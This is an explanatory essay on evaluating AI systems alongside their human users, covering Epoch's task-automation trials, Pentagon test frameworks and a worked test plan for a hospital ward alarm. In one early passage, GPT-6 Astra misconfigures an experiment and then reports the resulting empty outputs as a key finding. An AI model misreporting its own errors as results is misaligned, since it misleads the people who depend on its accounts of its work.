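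An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of items met on the checklist Epoch would use for an employee, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent, although Astra was ahead on the index.

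Hong and colleagues call 65 percent a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The missing items may also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. On a checklist, it could still get credit for running the experiment and writing up a result, even though the result was wrong.

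The finding that no model passed any task may partly reflect how Epoch selected the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The averages also cover only 11 equally weighted tasks, so a model could fall 17 points behind by scoring 62 points lower on three of them and the same on the other eight.

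Results for freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's work on a project with that of a paid professional. Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best model at the index's launch. This pass-or-fail count suits a client who would send flawed work back, while Epoch's checklist is more useful to an employer who would fix it. Neither measures how long the fixing takes. To measure that, Epoch would have to time its staff as they fixed the models' drafts.

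### The Pentagon's framework for people and AI

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a framework for testing how people work with AI, the *Human Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Capabilities Framework*. Much of it concerns whether operators understand a system well enough to use it for their intended purpose.

One of its hypothetical cases is a classifier that always gives its best guess, used by an operator who thinks it can answer "I don't know". Suppose the classifier names types of vehicle, and is right 93 percent of the time about types it learned in training. If one vehicle in ten is of a type it has never met, it still names something, and its labels are right only

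$$0.9\times0.93\approx84\text{ percent}$$

of the time. The operator expects silence about unfamiliar vehicles and so believes every label deserves 93 percent confidence. A test that contains only familiar vehicles can't reveal the mistake. A tester could reveal it in a minute by showing the operator an unfamiliar vehicle and asking what the classifier will do.

Here the operator's mental model is wrong about what the system can output. The operator also needs boundary awareness, because even someone who knows that the classifier always guesses may not know which vehicles were missing from its training data. Telling the operator that it always guesses can take one sentence, but teaching someone to recognise unfamiliar cases takes examples, and the developers may not have a full list.

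Under the framework, testers also judge accuracy against the task. A report that places a vehicle within 50 metres of its true position may be good enough for sending a patrol to look, but not for firing artillery near a village. Testers therefore have to know what the operator will do with the information before they decide how accurate it should be. They also have to observe directly how operators rely on the system, including when it is wrong, because trust scores are a poor guide to reliance.

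Usability, in this framework, means turning the operator's intent into action. The framework's example is an aim assist, software that steadies or corrects a weapon's aim. An operator deliberately aims to miss, perhaps to fire a warning shot, and the software corrects the shot into a hit. A test that counts only hits would score this as perfect performance. The flaw would never appear in a test where every shooter is trying to hit the target, and making the software more accurate would make the flaw worse.

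On the ward, too, a dying patient may have chosen comfort care, so the nurse switches off the alarm at that bed. If the software turns the alarm back on because the patient's readings are getting worse, its prediction is correct, but it has overruled both the patient and the nurse. Testers can look for such faults by including tasks in which the right action is unusual, such as missing on purpose or leaving a patient undisturbed. Operators have to supply these tasks, because a developer working from the specification would have little reason to think of them.

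### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws on the CDAO's frameworks and acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Models may have millions or billions of parameters, small changes in input can change their output, and developers keep altering the systems. One test result therefore supports only limited conclusions about how a system will perform in other situations.

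The guidebook's main remedy is to bring testers in early, when they can object to untestable requirements and influence the plan for how people will use the system while that plan is still easy to change. It includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the subjects to test during development, so testers can find out before the operational test whether operators misunderstand the system.

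The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI is a set of rules written by people, on the grounds that ordinary software testing covers them. It would therefore cover eCART, which learned from data, but not NEWS, which staff can add up by hand. This distinction makes sense for testing software but matters less for testing how nurses use the scores, since they could mistake a low NEWS score for an all-clear as easily as a low eCART score.

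The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to designers, developers and testers. It also describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. Its methods include searching automatically for the conditions where a system starts to fail, and runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor switches the system to a safe fallback when something goes wrong.

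It also recommends task-based certification, which permits a system to perform particular tasks as it demonstrates that it can do them. A hospital could likewise approve an alarm for breathing problems only on wards with continuous monitors.

The September guidebook leaves out decision aids that don't act physically, so it would not cover the ward alarm. The Department of Defense also concedes that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. Testers still have to borrow methods from researchers to assess whether an operator understands a system.

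### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who found that nursing students did worse with misleading predictions than with none, call their approach joint activity testing. They test the person and the machine together on a range of cases, including some where the machine does badly. This shows how joint performance changes with conditions, which a single average would not show.

For the ward alarm, testers would first run the alarm on a collection of old cases. They would sort the cases by how well the alarm did, from clearly right to badly misleading, and choose some from every part of the range. They should include patients whom nurses judge easily but the alarm gets wrong, since these are the patients it could harm. Each nurse would then judge some cases with the alarm and others without it. The testers would vary which cases came with the alarm, so that differences between cases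 would not be mistaken for effects of the alarm. Finally, they would compare nurses' results with and without the alarm at each level of its performance.

The results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| How well the alarm does | Share of cases on the ward | Nurses alone | Nurses with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 85% | 88% right | 96% right |
| Moderately | 10% | 85% right | 84% right |
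| Badly | 5% | 90% right | 45% right |

If the test contains equal numbers of each, nurses score 88 percent alone and 75 percent with the alarm, which looks disastrous. But the testers included so many bad cases on purpose. To estimate performance on the ward, they have to weight each result $J_k$ by the share $q_k$ of real cases at that level:

$$\bar J=\sum_k q_kJ_k.$$

This gives 88 percent for nurses alone and 92 percent with the alarm. The alarm helps on average, but it halves nurses' success rate with one patient in 20. If the share of cases it handles badly rose from 5 to about 13 percent, and the share it handles well fell by the same amount, the average benefit would disappear. The hospital therefore needs the joint test to measure how nurses perform at each level, and its own records to determine how often each level occurs.

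Testing people and software separately is a risky way to estimate how they will perform together. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, simulated different ways for people and AI to search for roadside bombs. The results of the combined arrangements did not fall between those of the cases expected to bound them. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. A simulation can't show how large such effects would be with real soldiers, but these results are a good reason to vary test conditions that look unimportant. On the ward, that might mean repeating the test with 12 patients per nurse instead of six.

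### Assurance cases

Testing produces many results, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify using the system. An assurance case is a written argument for that decision. It starts with a claim about a particular use, for example that nurses on the surgical wards will notice deteriorating patients sooner with version 3 of the alarm, without neglecting other patients. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, attaches evidence to each, and records what could undermine the argument. An independent reviewer then looks for gaps.

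| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds early enough to act | Stored charts, as they stood at the time | Treatment that hid a patient's decline |
| Nurses know what silence means | Nurses' predictions of what the alarm will do | Agency staff who missed the training |
| Nurses catch enough of its errors | Simulated shifts | Less checking after months of use |
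| False alarms leave time for other patients | A month of running the alarm unseen | A winter with more patients per nurse |
| Staff notice when the alarm stops working | Drills in which engineers cut the data feed | A fault that leaves the screen looking normal |

An argument that depends on several claims can be weak even when each claim is strong, just as small errors add up over the steps of a patient transfer. If five independent claims each have a 93 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 70 percent. A reviewer who finds every row of the table convincing should therefore be less confident in the whole argument than in any single row.

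Whoever writes a safety case usually wants it approved, so it is tempting to collect only favourable evidence. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The column of doubts is therefore as important as the evidence, and the reviewer should be free to add to it.

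An assurance case can also give operators reasons for their trust. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, links assurance and justified confidence to gaining users' acceptance. A nurse who reads that nobody has tested the alarm with agency staff learns something useful, even if she likes the alarm less.

Some organisations summarise progress with a readiness level instead. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked in real operations. Researchers have proposed AI versions that add checks on data and on monitoring after release. These levels help managers see what kind of testing comes next, but a high level earned in one setting does not automatically apply in another. An alarm could reach level 9 in intensive care and have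 no evidence to support its use on a ward where staff chart every eight hours.

### A test plan for the ward alarm

The hospital would first write down its intent. "Improve patient safety" is too broad to test, and "93 percent accuracy on stored records" is too narrow. It might instead aim for a nurse to reach at least four in five patients with failing breathing or circulation within 30 minutes of the first clear sign, as two doctors later judge from the chart, and for no nurse to have to answer more than three false alarms per shift.

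It would also list outcomes that are unacceptable whatever the average benefit. One might be that the alarm stays quiet because readings have stopped arriving, and nothing on the screen shows this. Another might be that nurses skip scheduled checks because the alarm is quiet. Night nurses should help write the list, since they know about limits that managers have never had to state.

Next, nurses, doctors and former patients would agree how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They should do this before seeing any results, or the hospital could choose whichever number favours the product it already likes. They don't need an exact figure. In Edelson and colleagues' counts, eCART beat NEWS as long as avoiding one miss was worth fewer than about 630 false alarms, so people split between 20 and 200 would have made the same choice.

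A tester could then show each nurse 20 charts, ten of which set off the alarm, and ask her to predict whether it will sound for each one. The split is even because a nurse who always answered "quiet" would do very well on ordinary charts. Someone guessing at random has only about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right. The charts should include a patient with no readings since midnight and one with signs of a stroke. The tester should look at those two answers separately, because a nurse could get 18 right overall and still hold the belief about the alarm that is most likely to harm a patient.

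Asking nurses whether the alarm's output is *correct* for each chart also tests boundary awareness. A nurse may correctly predict that the alarm will stay quiet for a stroke without realising that its silence should worry her.

Meanwhile, engineers would probe the limits by changing one thing at a time in real charts. They might remove the latest readings to see how old the data can get before the alarm misses too many patients. If performance only gets worse as the data age, they can halve the range with each round by testing six hours first, then three or nine. Four rounds would narrow 12 hours to 45 minutes. Each round would need a batch of charts. In some charts, engineers should also change two things at once, because old readings might matter much more in patients on certain drugs.

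Simulated shifts would show how nurses rely on the alarm. The hospital needs to know how often nurses judge correctly when the alarm is right ($r$) and when it is wrong ($w$). If 30 nurses each see 20 cases from a 93 percent accurate alarm, it will be wrong in about 42 of the 600 cases. An estimate of $w$ near 50 percent would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. If the alarm is instead wrong in 240 cases, the uncertainty falls to about 6 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same nurse tend to be alike.

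So many errors could make nurses more suspicious than they would be on the ward. The testers can reduce this effect by withholding outcomes until the end, and check for it by giving another group the usual proportion of errors. They should also count misses and false alarms separately, since a nurse may be good at dismissing needless alarms but not notice when a necessary one fails to sound. Nurses should have other patients to care for during the simulated shift, because an alarm is much easier to check when there is nothing else to do.

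If the alarm gets this far, the hospital has to compare it with current practice. The hospital could first run the alarm for a month without showing nurses the output, to count how often it would have sounded on the hospital's own wards. Then it could introduce the alarm to a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Testers would record how soon nurses reached deteriorating patients and whether other patients got their medicines and checks on time.

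The hospital would most like to know whether the alarm prevents deaths and emergency transfers, but this is hard to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, a trial needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

stays in each, where $p$ is the usual rate of the outcome. In Edelson and colleagues' hospitals the rate was 4.6 percent. Detecting a fall of half a percentage point would take about 28,000 stays per group, and more if patients on the same ward have similar outcomes. One hospital may have to settle for measuring how quickly nurses respond, which is only a proxy. Several hospitals that pooled their results could do better.

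The hospital would repeat parts of the plan after every update. Its engineers would keep a private set of charts, run the old and new versions of the alarm on it, and list the cases that only the old version got right. If these cases are few and harmless, staff might need only a note. If the alarm now misses a kind of patient it used to catch, the nurses should repeat the prediction test. A new charting system or a cut in night staff should also trigger a retest, even if the alarm hasn't changed.

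### When testing is worth its cost

Few hospitals could afford the whole plan for every piece of software, and most software doesn't need it. Let $q$ be the chance that a system is unfit, $d$ the chance that a test would detect this, and $L$ the loss from using an unfit system. A test may also wrongly reject a good system, with probability $f$, and lose its benefit $B$. If the test costs $K$, it is worth doing when

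$$q\,d\,L>K+(1-q)\,f\,B.$$

Suppose the alarm has a one in five chance of being unfit, and using an unfit one would cost the hospital $500,000. A test that catches half of unfit alarms saves $50,000 on average. If it also rejects 5 percent of good alarms, each worth $300,000, the hospital loses $12,000 on average, so the test is worth up to $38,000. It would be worth almost nothing for the wristband scanner, where the loss is a second scan. The prediction test is a good first test when money is short, because 20 nurses can do it in half an hour each.

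A harder objection is that testers cannot probe a boundary nobody has thought of. They can estimate how much they are missing, though. Under a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, if $n$ cases reveal $n_1$ kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next case shows a kind nobody has seen is about

$$\frac{n_1}{n}.$$

If six kinds of failure each occur once in 2,000 trial cases, the chance that a new case will produce a kind of failure not seen in the trial is about 0.3 percent. A ward that uses the alarm 1,000 times a month should expect some of these failures. The estimate assumes that future cases resemble the trial, so it doesn't account for changes in the ward itself. Patriot's flight tests had the same limitation.

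Runtime assurance covers some of the remaining risk. The ward's monitor could simply display a message that a patient's last reading is six hours old. It would not catch every unknown failure, because someone has to think of old readings first, but no one needs to know in advance which patients will have them.

Fast updates are a problem for any test that takes months. If the developer changes the alarm every four weeks and the hospital's trial takes 12, the results describe a version that nobody uses any more. The hospital can ask the developer to hold the version fixed, but that delays improvements too. Or it can run its private charts through each update overnight and involve the nurses only when an update changes what they would see. Testing by hand can also be fast. Epoch published grades for the successors to both leading models less than a month after publishing its October results.

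If the tool works, delaying its use can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the alarm would prevent two deaths a month and a 30 percent chance that it would cause one a month. Using it immediately would prevent an average of 1.1 deaths a month, or about 40 over the three years the hospital expects to keep it. If a three-month test could reliably show whether the alarm prevents deaths or causes them, the hospital could use it for the remaining 33 months only if it prevents them, which would prevent about 46 deaths on average. Testing first therefore prevents more deaths, unless the test takes longer than about eight months.

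That comparison assumes the hospital would never notice the harm without a test. If ordinary monitoring would reveal a harmful alarm after a year, using the alarm immediately would prevent about 47 deaths, slightly more than testing it first. Introducing it ward by ward could prevent more deaths than either approach, about 48 if half the wards on average had the alarm during the three months, and the hospital would still find out whether to keep it. Three months is probably too short to measure an effect on deaths, so the hospital would need earlier signs, such as nurses responding more slowly or skipping checks at beds where the alarm is quiet.
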